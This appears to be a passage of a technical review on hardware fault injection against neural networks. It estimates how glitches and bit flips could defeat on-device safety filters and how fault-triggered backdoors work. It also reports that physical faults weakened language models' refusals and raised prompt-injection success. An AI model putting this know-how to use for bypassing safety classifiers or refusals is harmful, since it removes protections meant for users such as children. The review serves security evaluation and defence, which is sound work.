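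A product would need a more tolerant version of both checks, because rounding can make correct probabilities add up to 0.9999999, and a sigmoid output that rounds to exactly 1 makes the inverse function divide by zero. The checks protect only the output function. If a fault corrupts the raw scores before softmax, softmax will still turn them into probabilities that add up to 1, and a fault after the check can still change the choice of class.

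### Favouring or suppressing a class

Ordoñez and Yang used clock glitches on an FPGA configured as a neural accelerator. They tested three models for ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell furthest, to between 10% and 20%, when the glitch came near the end of the run, while the accelerator was computing the final scores. It computed these scores in order, one small group of classes at a time, so an attacker could choose which group to corrupt. Up to 93% of the pictures were classified into the chosen range of classes.

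This control might not carry over to a two-class filter. The accelerator computed 8 to 16 classes at once, so it would compute both of the filter's scores together, and the attacker could not target just one by timing the glitch. The researchers had also placed the glitching circuit on the same FPGA as the accelerator. Someone holding a phone does not have that kind of access to its clock.

The last step is often argmax, which compares the scores and picks the class with the highest. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used one clock glitch to disturb this comparison in a model for handwritten digits, again on an FPGA. The glitch made argmax skip a class they had chosen, so pictures from that class got a different label. This worked 80% to 87% of the time and did not affect pictures from other classes.

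Malik and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These figures presumably describe only the class under attack, since losing one digit out of ten would reduce overall accuracy by only about ten percentage points. The drops of 80 and 87 points also match the reported success rates exactly. Because the scores themselves stayed correct, checking that the probabilities add up to 1 would not detect this fault.

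### Pulses at a commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial USB accelerator, lets researchers see and change much less of what the chip is doing than microcontrollers and FPGAs do. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) sent electromagnetic pulses at the stick while it classified handwritten digits. They could not target a particular layer because they did not know exactly when the stick ran each one. With the best settings, 21% of attempts caused a misclassification, 32% caused a system error and 47% caused no successful fault. Finding those settings took millions of injections, most of which had no useful effect or caused a crash.

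The misclassifications took two forms. In one, a few values in the first fully connected layer jumped from around −2 to around 2,046, and the model gave a wrong digit a probability of 1. In the other, many smaller errors after the second convolutional layer spread the probability over several digits. In Bhasin and colleagues' example, the correct digit's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.24, and a wrong digit had the highest probability, 0.34. Some pulses changed about 300 values in the first convolutional layer, but these changes were small and the classification stayed the same.

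It is unclear how many of these faults were transient. Kučerák and colleagues, who later tested the same type of stick with larger models, note that the earlier work did not establish whether errors lasted beyond the picture being processed when the fault was injected. In their tests, the large drops in accuracy all came from persistent faults. Smaller drops occurred in 1 of 256 trials with one model, 7 of 256 with another and 41 of 256 with the third, and some of these also persisted.

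However, their experiment was poorly suited to finding errors in single pictures. Each trial covered 512 pictures, and the researchers counted a change in accuracy only if it amounted to more than about five pictures. A single wrong verdict would have counted as "unchanged", although letting through one nude photo would be a failure for a filter. When the pulse came during classification, faults also hung the device in 19% of trials with two of the models and 40% with the third.

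### A fault that activates planted behaviour

Hommes and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and used a fault to activate it. The trigger is usually something in the picture, such as a small pattern, but theirs was a wrong value that only a fault would produce. They found a fault that reliably changed one byte to a known value, then trained the model or edited its weights so that this value made the model output a class of their choice. Without the fault, the model classified pictures about as well as a normal one.

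The table shows two reported rates for models on a Cortex-M4 chip. The fault success rate is the share of attempts that produced the intended wrong value. The backdoor success rate is the share of successful faults after which the model chose the planted class.

| Pictures and step attacked | Fault success, EMFI | Fault success, voltage glitch | Chosen class after a successful fault |
|---|---|---|---|
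| Digits, input copying | 34.3% | 32.2% | 100% |
| Digits, first convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Digits, second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, one multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not tested | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |

The last column alone makes the electromagnetic attack look much more effective than it was. On CIFAR-10, one pulse had a 5.8% chance of producing the chosen class, so an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average. For the multiply-and-add instruction, the first success came after a median of six attempts. The column is hardly misleading for voltage glitches in the convolutional layers, which almost always worked. But the researchers had made the program signal when the target step began, and they acknowledge that the attack would be harder without that signal.

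A single fault of this kind did not affect the accuracy of a normal model, so the attack depends on earlier access to the model or its training data, and physical access to the phone is not enough. Someone who corrupted a safety filter's training data might be able to carry out the attack. Checking that the phone had the official version of the model would not prevent this, because the official version would contain the backdoor.

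Ordinary backdoor detectors may not help much either. Hommes and colleagues tested four. For digits, all four found a backdoor triggered by a pixel, but only one found the version triggered in the second convolutional layer. For CIFAR-10, three found the pixel version and none found the deeper one. Most of these detectors look for triggers in the input image, and the deeper trigger never appears there.

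The researchers also protected the copying step by computing each pixel twice with different random numbers and comparing the results. Of 500 pulses, 21.4% triggered the alarm and none produced a successful attack. This protection assumes that a fault does not corrupt both computations in the same way. It would also add a lot of computation inside the model, where it would replace one multiply-and-add instruction with ten.

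### Which errors get past a safety filter

Papers in this field use the word "targeted" for different results. Bhasin and colleagues caused random misclassification, in which the attacker does not control the wrong label. Malik and colleagues suppressed one class but did not choose what replaced it. Hommes and colleagues forced a class they had chosen. The softmax attack forced only the first class in the list. Ordoñez and Yang could choose a group of classes but not an individual class.

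If a filter has only two classes, the only way to misclassify a harmful picture is to label it "harmless", so a random misclassification does as much damage as a targeted one. An attack that looks weak when tested on a classifier of the ten digits could therefore be enough against a simple nudity filter.

When a filter has several classes, a random error may land in another class that it also blocks. Suppose a filter blocks four of its ten classes, and a fault replaces the right label with any of the other nine with equal probability. A harmful picture would get through in six cases out of nine, or 67%. Suppressing only the nudity class would also be unreliable, because violence might have the next-highest score. Only an attacker who could force a harmless class would succeed every time the fault worked.

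The effect of a fault also depends on the rule that turns scores into a verdict. Some filters might block a picture only if a harmful class reaches 0.5. With the fault that spread the probability over several digits, the highest at 0.34, such a filter would let the picture through whichever class scored highest. A filter that displayed a picture only if "harmless" reached 0.5 would block it.

The same random errors can block harmless content. In the ten-class example, a fault while the classifier is checking a harmless picture would produce a blocked class in four cases out of nine. Most pictures on most phones are harmless, so faults at random moments would mainly cause false alarms. If one picture in 200 were harmful and a fault reversed the verdict on a randomly chosen picture, 199 out of 200 faults would block something harmless. An attacker avoids this by causing the fault while the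 phone is checking the harmful picture, which is much easier for the phone's owner than for a stranger.

Video makes it harder for an attacker to cause a missed detection. Suppose a drone stops if it detects a hazard in any of ten successive frames. An attacker who could suppress each detection with a probability of 34.3%, the best electromagnetic rate in the table, would suppress all ten only about twice in 100,000 attempts, if the frames were independent. To make the drone stop for no reason, the attacker would need only one false detection. If the drone instead stopped only after several detections in a row, a false stop would require several false detections, and suppressing one frame could be enough to hide a real hazard.

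All of this reasoning about filters is inference, because the classifiers in these experiments sorted digits, clothes, animals and everyday objects, and nobody involved tested whether a phone would display a picture it should have blocked. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier lines of work on physical faults in neural networks and mention no safety filter in any of the entries. In the nearest later test, reported in *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used physical faults to weaken the trained refusals of small language models on edge boards, but they assumed that no separate filter checked the input or output.

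## Faults in stored weights

A persistent fault in a stored weight can affect every later picture, so an attacker does not need the precise timing that made many attacks on running classifiers difficult. The damage depends largely on which copy of the weights changes and on the number format in which they are stored.

### Where the weights are

A phone loads a model from flash into DRAM, and the chip then copies the weights in portions into fast on-chip memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Many microcontrollers have too little working memory to hold the model, so they read each weight straight from flash when they need it.

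| Copy of the weights | When a disturbance can change it | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in flash | At any time, in one experiment even with the power off | Until someone rewrites the model file |
| On its way out of flash | During the read | One use, or until the next reload if the device keeps a copy in DRAM |
| In DRAM | From loading until the phone frees the memory | Until the next reload |
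| In on-chip memory | While the chip holds those weights | Until other weights replace them, or until a reload if the whole model stays there |

*Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (2024) describes laser faults in the flash memory of an unpowered microcontroller. Because the chip was not running, the researchers did not have to synchronise the laser with it. The method could suit an attacker who repairs or resells devices. The researchers used the faults to attack encryption and did not test a classifier.

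*Fault Model Analysis of DRAM under Electromagnetic Fault Injection Attack* (Liu, Guo and Tang, 2023) tested several types of memory chip by sending electromagnetic pulses at them while a separate processor read from them. Two DRAM chips produced 0.28 and 0.48 errors per 100 pulses, compared with 0.08 for flash and 0.05 for SRAM. An EEPROM chip, a slower relative of flash, produced none. The study tested only one or two chips of each type, so the ranking may not hold for other products.

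On the DRAM chip studied most closely, every fault corrupted several bytes, and far more faults were persistent than transient. Some faults made the chip return data from a different address whenever the processor read the affected one. If that chip had held a classifier, these address faults would have made the model use its own weights in the wrong places, and a check for values outside the normal range would not have detected them.

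Weights are also vulnerable while being loaded, especially from FRAM, a memory in some low-power devices that keeps its contents without power. Reading an FRAM cell erases it, so the chip has to write the value back each time. Huber and Schink (2025), in *Be Write Back*, disturbed this step and left lasting errors in memory that the program had only tried to read. Restarting the device does not repair these errors, because the cells have already lost their original values.

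Goswami, Chetry and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers whose INT8 weights were stored in FRAM. According to Breier and colleagues' summary in *The Weight of a Bit*, electromagnetic pulses during loading corrupted the weights and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos by up to 40%. Small models lost the most accuracy, presumably because larger ones had more redundant weights. *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, reports the same maximum loss for what appears to be the same work and adds that the pulses had this effect at specific regions of the chip.

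### Two bit flips

INT8 normally uses two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 3 is 00000011, or 2 + 1. If the top bit flips, the byte becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. Flipping any other single bit changes the weight by less. Flipping the lowest bit, for instance, turns 3 into 2.

The model multiplies the stored whole number by a scale to get the weight it uses. With a scale of 0.01, the flip changes the weight from 0.03 to −1.25. If the incoming activation is 2, the unit's sum falls by 2.56. A drop of that size in a small layer near the output might change the classifier's verdict, but it could have little effect on a unit that adds up thousands of products.

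The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, works like scientific notation in base two. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and an ordinary number has the value

v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

Here s is the sign bit, e is the exponent bits read as a whole number, and 1.m is a number between 1 and 2 whose digits after the point are the fraction bits. For 0.5, e is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction bits are all zero. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The product of this weight and almost any activation is then far larger than the other terms in the sum.

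Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, while the INT8 flip subtracts a fixed amount. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, where that exponent bit is always 0, so flipping it makes almost any of them enormous. Most other FP32 bits are much less dangerous. For example, flipping the highest fraction bit turns 0.5 into 0.75, and flipping the lowest changes 0.5 by less than a ten-millionth.

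Shorter formats follow the same pattern. FP16, the 16-bit floating-point format, has only five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768. INT4 stores whole numbers from −8 to 7, so flipping the top bit turns 3 into −5. This shifts the weight by half the range, as in INT8. However, one faulty byte can corrupt two INT4 weights.

According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), the largest possible error grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer format, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point format. The paper rates plain integers as highly resilient and floating-point numbers as fragile. Formats that also store a scale and a zero point (the integer that represents zero) rank between the two because a fault can hit the scale.

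Many INT8 models have this weakness because they store their scales as floating-point numbers. If the top exponent bit of a scale of 0.01 flipped, the scale would become about 3.4 × 10^36 and ruin every weight that used it. The scales take up a tiny fraction of the model's memory, so a small random fault would usually miss them, but an attacker who could choose which bit to flip would not need to touch the weights.

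### One pulse on four number formats

Real pulses often change far more than one bit. In February 2026, Breier and colleagues compared the number formats FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4 by corrupting the weights of four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in each format. All four were trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They loaded a segment of up to 4 megabytes of a model's weights into a separate SRAM chip, hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse and read the weights back. They put the damaged segment into the model and used it to classify 4,096 pictures on an ordinary graphics processor. They repeated this with different segments to make 352 damaged models.

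A pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average, depending on the format, which is at least two million wrong bits in a full segment. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first choice was correct. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

| Model and format | No fault | Fault near the start | Fault in the middle | Fault near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
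| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |

The floating-point models' accuracy collapsed almost completely after a single pulse. The main exception was FP16 VGG-11 when the fault hit its last segment, which was only 1.4 megabytes long. INT8 VGG-11 stayed close to its normal accuracy, at about 70%, but only when the fault hit the middle of the network. When the fault hit near the start, its accuracy collapsed as completely as that of the floating-point models.

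Two effects explain the floating-point collapse. Some weights became enormous. In one segment of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and reached about ±3.4 × 10^38 afterwards. Others became NaN ("not a number"), the format's value for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. On average, 1.27% of the FP32 weights in a segment became NaN. If these were spread evenly, the probability that a unit with 1,000 incoming weights had no NaN among them would be about three in a million.

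INT8 cannot represent NaN or any value outside the range −128 to 127. VGG-11 also has one layer that takes up about 98 megabytes in INT8, roughly three-quarters of the model. A pulse that hit this layer changed only about 0.6% of its weights. In FP32 the layer is four times as large, so a pulse could reach only about 1% of it, yet the model still collapsed. The layer's size alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the number format must also matter.

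However, the errors in this experiment may have favoured INT8. Whole rows of bytes changed to 11111110. In two's complement this is only −2, close to zero, although Breier and colleagues write that bytes like this push an integer weight to its largest value. Four such bytes make four INT8 weights of −2, or one FP32 weight of about −1.7 × 10^38. A pulse that flipped mainly top bits could damage an INT8 model much more.

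The errors also appeared at the same addresses, even on different days. The 352 damaged models are therefore better treated as one error pattern applied to different parts of several networks than as 352 independent faults. The memory chip had no error-correcting code, and the classifications ran on undamaged hardware, so the experiment isolates the effect of wrong weights but does not show how often a pulse aimed at a complete device would corrupt them.

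Small transient errors in early layers often fade, but the pulses that caused the collapse corrupted large numbers of weights near the start of the network. Each wrong filter weight affects thousands of values because the layer uses it across the whole picture. In VGG-11, a single segment covered the first few layers completely.

ResNet-18 is probably a better guide than VGG-11 to how a nudity filter on a phone would respond to faults, because it is much smaller. In INT8 it occupies only three segments, and a pulse at any of them cut its accuracy to below 7%. INT8 lets a large model tolerate some random damage, but a compact safety classifier may tolerate little.

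### A few chosen bits

A model that tolerates random bit errors can still fail when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. In a simulation by Rakin, He and Fan, described in the 2021 overview by Dumont and colleagues, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%. By contrast, most of the 8-bit models in the pulse experiment survived at least one fault that corrupted far more bits.

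Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, then tested chosen bits on real hardware. They used the laser method described earlier to make the top bits of 8-bit weights read as 1 when a microcontroller loaded the weights from flash during each classification. This turns 3 into −125, for example. Negative weights were unaffected because their top bit was already 1, so every successful fault reduced a weight by 128.

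The model recognised handwritten digits and had 620 weights and biases, or 4,960 bits. Five wrong bits reduced its accuracy from 92% to 39%, and ten reduced it to 25%, after which further faults made no difference. The results closely matched a simulation the researchers had used to choose the weights. In an even smaller model that identified three species of iris, five wrong bits reduced accuracy from 96% to 30%, about the level of guessing.

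Because these faults were transient, the attacker would have to repeat the laser shots for every picture. Dumont and colleagues had opened the chip, knew every weight in the model and had modified the program to send a signal that triggered the laser. They were testing the worst case for a security evaluation, and a stranger with brief access to a phone would have none of these advantages.

Keeping the weights secret may offer little protection, though. In a simulation of a larger digit model, the same researchers recovered 91.9% of the top bits by setting each one to 1 and observing whether the outputs changed. They consider this enough to train a close copy of the model. A phone's owner may also be able to extract the model file with software.

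### Faults in an idle accelerator

In May 2026, Kučerák and colleagues published tests of the Neural Compute Stick 2, which covered persistent faults in a complete device. They ran 1,536 trials at one sensitive spot, with 256 for each combination of three models and two situations. When the pulse arrived, the stick was either classifying ImageNet pictures or idle with a model already loaded.

The researchers sorted the results into four classes. "Unchanged" meant that accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal. "Minor" meant a larger change, up to 50 points. "Major persistent" meant a drop of more than 50 points that lasted until they reloaded the model. In the fourth class, the stick stopped responding and had to be power-cycled. The table adds up the results for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11.

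| Outcome | Pulse during classification | Pulse while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 332 of 768 (43%) | 404 of 768 (53%) |
| Minor change | 49 (6%) | 60 (8%) |
| Collapse until reload | 188 (24%) | 190 (25%) |
| Device failure | 199 (26%) | 114 (15%) |

Depending on the model, 18% to 31% of trials ended in a lasting collapse. Accuracy then stayed below about 5%, compared with a normal 71% to 78%. The stick kept returning answers without an error message. Reloading the model restored its accuracy every time.

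The collapses were about as common while the stick was idle, which is a problem for any design that checks the model only when it loads. Such a check compares the weights with a trusted record or runs a known picture through the model, so it misses any later change. Before each trial, Kučerák and colleagues ran a check of the second kind, classifying a reference picture and continuing only if the answer was correct. All 190 models that collapsed after an idle pulse had therefore just passed this check. To catch the fault, the device would have to repeat the check while the model was in use.

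All 60 minor changes after an idle pulse occurred in VGG-11. The two ResNet models remained normal, collapsed or stopped responding. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that VGG-11's wide final layers can absorb some corrupted values, which fits the results from the separate memory chip. They could not test this because they could not see which layer a pulse had affected.

The pulses also may not have changed the weights at all. The persistent errors could have been in the weights, in the compiled instructions loaded with them, or in settings such as scaling factors. A reload would clear errors in any of the three, and checking only the weights would miss errors in the other two.

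The 18–31% range applies to a spot the researchers found through a long search. When they sent idle pulses at 2,750 random positions, only three clearly caused a collapse. They tested one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses to see how often it failed by itself. Still, at another setting, a collapse occurred in 10 of 64 trials on each of two days, so the results at a fixed spot do not look like chance.

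How long such a fault would last in a product depends on how often the software reloads the model. If a phone reloaded its nudity filter for each picture, a fault in DRAM would affect only one check, and a pulse between checks would have no effect. A security camera that loads its model at startup and runs for months would be much more exposed.

### A collapsed network as a safety filter

A model with near-zero accuracy on ImageNet almost never picks the right class out of 1,000. A filter with only two classes cannot fail in quite this way. If it gave every picture the same answer, it would block everything or let everything through, and a reader could tell which from its accuracy only by knowing the mix of pictures in the test.

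Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are harmful. A filter that always answers "harmless" is 95% accurate but blocks nothing, while one that always answers "harmful" is 5% accurate but lets no harmful picture through. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures, both would be 50% accurate. To judge the danger, a tester would need to report separately the share of harmful pictures let through and the share of harmless ones blocked.

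Kučerák and colleagues examined the raw outputs of ResNet-50 in 22 collapses. In 12 of them, some scores had reached the limits of the stick's number format, and the model gave every picture the same class. That class varied between collapses even though the pulse settings were the same. In the other 10, the scores stayed in their normal range. The model still used about 350 different classes, down from about 640, and gave the same class as the undamaged model for roughly 23% of pictures.

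A two-class filter that collapsed in the first way would presumably get stuck on "harmless" in some cases and on "harmful" in the rest. Nobody has measured the proportions, which could be far from equal. The second kind of collapse would be harder to notice, because the filter would probably still block some harmful pictures while letting others through.

An attacker who owns the phone could handle this uncertainty by repeating the attack. If a quarter of pulses caused a collapse and half of those collapses left the filter stuck on "harmless", success would take eight attempts on average, with a reload after each failure. Someone with only one chance to disable a child's filter would be just as likely to make it block every picture. That would draw attention, and restarting the phone would probably fix it. A filter stuck on "harmless" could go unnoticed for much longer, because most pictures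 are harmless and would appear as usual.

With floating-point weights, the effect of a fault might depend on how a programmer wrote a single comparison. If the corrupted weights turn the final score into NaN, any test of whether it is above, below or equal to a threshold comes out false. A program that blurs a picture only when the score is at least 0.5 would then display every picture, while one that displays a picture only when the score is below 0.5 would blur every picture. The two programs behave identically for every ordinary score, so normal testing would not reveal the difference.

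## From laboratory boards to phones and language models

Most published experiments with physical faults used small image classifiers, but chatbots and many text guards are language models with billions of weights. In simulations, a few chosen bit flips can ruin a large language model, and physical faults do flip bits in real chips. This is not enough to conclude that someone with physical access to a phone can ruin its language model or steer it into giving answers it should refuse. The simulated attacker chooses which bits to flip, and someone holding a coil over a chip usually can't.

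### Chosen flips, random flips and noise

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for single bits that would wreck a language model if flipped. Their main tests covered seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With 16-bit floating-point weights, one simulated flip cut the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, from 77% to 0% on a four-option multiple-choice exam. With INT8 weights, a single flip pushed a model's accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 tests.

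Guessing would score 25% on this exam, so a model that scores 0% has probably stopped producing valid answers. An attacker could use such a flip to disable a chatbot, but not to get a coherent reply to a harmful request. If the model were a text guard, the outcome would depend on what the surrounding software did when it received no valid verdict.

Bits this damaging are rare. In Qwen3-14B, Guo and colleagues found 40 bits, out of about 237 billion, that could each push exam accuracy below 25% when flipped. A random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in six billion tries. The true number of dangerous bits is probably higher, because the researchers tested only a shortlist and excluded flips that gave a weight an unusually large value. To search for these bits, an attacker would need a complete copy of the model, as the researchers had.

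Random flips usually do much less. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one random weight and then ran the damaged model as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. On smart-home tasks, a 27-billion-weight model's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. That average includes some complete failures. In another test, 1.3% to 11.3% of the damaged runs, depending on the model, got stuck repeating a single token until they reached a length limit.

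The effect on safety varied by model. In scenarios that tempt a model into harmful actions, the rate of those actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for one model but fell slightly for the other two. Rubey and colleagues also took one random fault that had caused a security failure and applied it to every task in a security test. Malicious instructions hidden in the model's input then succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the model performed ordinary tasks about as well as before. Because they chose this fault for its effect, the result is little evidence of how often random faults weaken security.

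In an image classifier, errors near the end of the computation are usually the most dangerous. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that language models are more vulnerable earlier, while they process the prompt and produce the first token of the answer. The model uses its earlier results and tokens to produce each new token, so an early error can affect the whole reply.

None of this establishes whether safety training breaks more easily than a model's other abilities. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, studied this question by adding random noise to the activations in every layer and having a separate model judge the replies to harmful requests. Noise raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27% while the replies stayed readable. Qwen2.5 was an exception, since it went straight from coherent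 refusals to incoherent or empty output. The noise, which they adjusted for each model to keep its text readable, disturbed all the layers throughout the reply. A pulse is much shorter and affects a smaller part of the computation, so these results are weak evidence about what a pulse would do. Horvath and colleagues found that simulated bit flips also weakened refusal behaviour in two small language models.

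### Pulses at a language model's weights

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *RegionAlign*, tested the second premise on a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. They loaded it in INT8 onto an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a development kit for robots and other edge devices, and made 2,500 attempts to corrupt it with electromagnetic pulses. Twelve attempts, or about 0.5%, changed stored weights. Each of the twelve changed a burst of 8 to 112 weights, typically flipping about four of the eight bits in a weight. Changes from 0 to 1 were about as common as changes from 1 to 0.

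No attempt hit the region of 4,096 bytes that the researchers had chosen beforehand. This does not mean that the chance was zero. If each attempt hits the region with probability p, the probability of 2,500 misses in a row is (1 − p)^2500. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an approximate 95% upper bound on p:

2,500 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/2,500, or 0.12%. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a success rate of up to about one in 830.

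The real rate was probably much lower. The region held only about one in 370,000 of the model's weights, so if the 12 bursts had landed at random, the chance of any hitting it would have been roughly 1 in 30,000. An attacker would have to aim the fault at the region, and Wang and colleagues report that this needed more precise timing than their equipment allowed.

Memory encryption probably explains why the errors came in bursts. According to Horvath and colleagues, Jetson boards of this type encrypt their DRAM by default. If a pulse flips one encrypted bit, decryption turns the whole 16-byte block around it into random bits. About half of those bits differ from the original, which matches the typical four out of eight. An attacker who disturbs encrypted memory therefore has practically no chance of changing only one chosen bit in a block. The chip has to decrypt the weights before it computes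 with them, so a fault after decryption could be more selective.

A random block can still harm a model with 16-bit floating-point weights. When Horvath and colleagues simulated one, at least 90 of 100 answers became gibberish in about 17% of cases for one model and 5% for another. This never happened in their simulations with INT8 weights, so a single burst like those on the Thor might do little to an INT8 language model.

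Wang and colleagues found that reordering a model's weights can group together bits that do damage when flipped. A supplier could use this to make one region of the weights more vulnerable without changing how the model normally behaves. In their most striking simulation, one flip in the target region raised a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 11.5 to 68.3. Flips in the same region hardly affected the model when its weights were in their original order or a random one.

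The argument's conclusion covers both ruining a model and steering it, which need different evidence. An attacker can ruin a model without choosing which bits to corrupt if the pulse corrupts enough of them, as Kučerák and colleagues found with image classifiers on a commercial accelerator. To steer a model, the attacker has to remove one behaviour and leave the rest of the model working. Horvath and colleagues removed refusals from two small language models with real faults on Jetson development kits, which supports the conclusion better than either premise does. They also describe a narrow margin between that result and a crash or incoherent text.

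### What repeated attempts add

An attacker with enough time can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 0.5% rate from the Thor experiment, the chance of changing weights somewhere in the model at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. For the chosen region, the upper bound of 0.12% gives a chance of at most about 11%.

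The formula can be badly wrong if the success rate depends on something that stays the same between attempts, such as the position of the coil. Suppose a pulse changes weights 5% of the time at one of ten positions and never at the other nine. The average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks a position at random and makes all 100 attempts there succeeds only about 10% of the time. An attacker who already knows the good position succeeds more than 99% of the time. Practising on an identical device may therefore help far more than making extra attempts on the target.

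Crashes also cut a series of attempts short. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of changing the weights and a 10% chance of crashing the device, the weights would change before the first crash only about 5% of the time. A phone's owner can restart it and continue, but restarting undoes any damage done so far. It can also move the model in memory, and Horvath and colleagues note that attackers may have to locate their target again. Someone trying to disable a stranger's security camera unnoticed might have to stop at the first crash.

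### From a development board to a phone

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a 4-nanometre chip used in many Android phones. Security engineers used electromagnetic pulses to disturb a security check while the phone was starting up, and gained full control of the chip. Between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded. At about one attempt per second, a successful attack takes roughly 2 to 17 minutes on average.

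Ledger sells cryptocurrency hardware wallets, so it has a commercial interest in portraying phones as insecure, but the article describes the attack in detail and includes MediaTek's reply. MediaTek did not dispute the result and said that electromagnetic attacks were out of scope for this chip, which it designed for consumer products and had not specifically hardened against them.

The experiment targeted start-up code, not a model's weights. Start-up code is also an easier target than a safety classifier, because it runs in much the same way each time, before Android and its apps have started. A classifier runs while the phone is doing many other things.

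On the Jetson boards, the memory chips sit beside the processor, and removing the heatsink exposes both, whereas many phones stack the memory on top of the processor to save space. A coil above such a stack would be closer to the memory than to the processor, and its field would pass through both. This would make it harder to disturb the processor alone, although a lasting fault in the memory might be no harder to cause.

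Phone processors also run much faster than the microcontrollers in many of the experiments on small classifiers. A 20-nanosecond disturbance would cover 2 clock periods on a 100-megahertz microcontroller and 50 on a 2.5-gigahertz phone processor, which can also run several instructions in each period. Skipping exactly one instruction, such as the branch that decides whether to display a picture, should therefore be harder on a phone.

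A locked phone also lacks the trigger signal that researchers added to their programs in several earlier experiments. Attackers can sometimes use the chip's own electromagnetic emissions instead, as Horvath and colleagues did. In their experiment, the timing still changed with prompt length and the order in which the chip scheduled its work. Timing matters less for a fault that stays in memory until the next reload.

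An attacker must also know where to inject the fault. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has studied a copy of the hardware and knows which part of memory holds which weights. A phone's owner can buy a second phone of the same type to study, but even an extracted model file doesn't show where the weights will be stored in memory. If the attacker cannot extract the model, Horvath and colleagues say finding a sensitive target would take trial and error on the device, but they did not test this.

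Even a perfected physical attack works on only one device at a time. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish a program that exploits it on millions of phones, but a physical attacker has to open each phone and position the coil again. Settings found on one phone might shorten the work on the next, which would help a repairer or reseller more than someone with only one phone.

### Keysight's work on cameras and AI agents

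Finding settings that work can take thousands or millions of attempts. Keysight, which sells fault-injection equipment, claims that AI agents can take over this search. In *Glitching Edge AI*, Keysight researchers van Woudenberg and Velegalati describe how voltage glitches on a commercial neural accelerator made an object detector miss real objects and report nonexistent ones. The device kept running and detected no fault. According to the session's description, agents built on language models then analyzed the detector's output and improved the attack overnight.

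A listing for a related webinar, Keysight's *Attacking AI with Fault Injection, Advancing FI with AI Assistance* (2026), identifies the detector as YOLOv5, a widely used model, and describes the research as preliminary. ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), a conference abstract, also reports missing and phantom detections on a commercial accelerator, often with high confidence, after thousands of trials. The errors are plausible, since other researchers have caused silent misclassifications on a commercial accelerator. But none of these descriptions gives a success rate, and the risk depends greatly on whether the detector misses an object once in ten glitches or once in a million.

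*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company, supports part of the claim about automation. It tested two automated search methods on three test boards that ran encryption, a password check and a simple loop. Both methods found a useful voltage glitch in every series of tests. For the encryption and the loop, they needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than existing methods. On the password check, the existing methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts.

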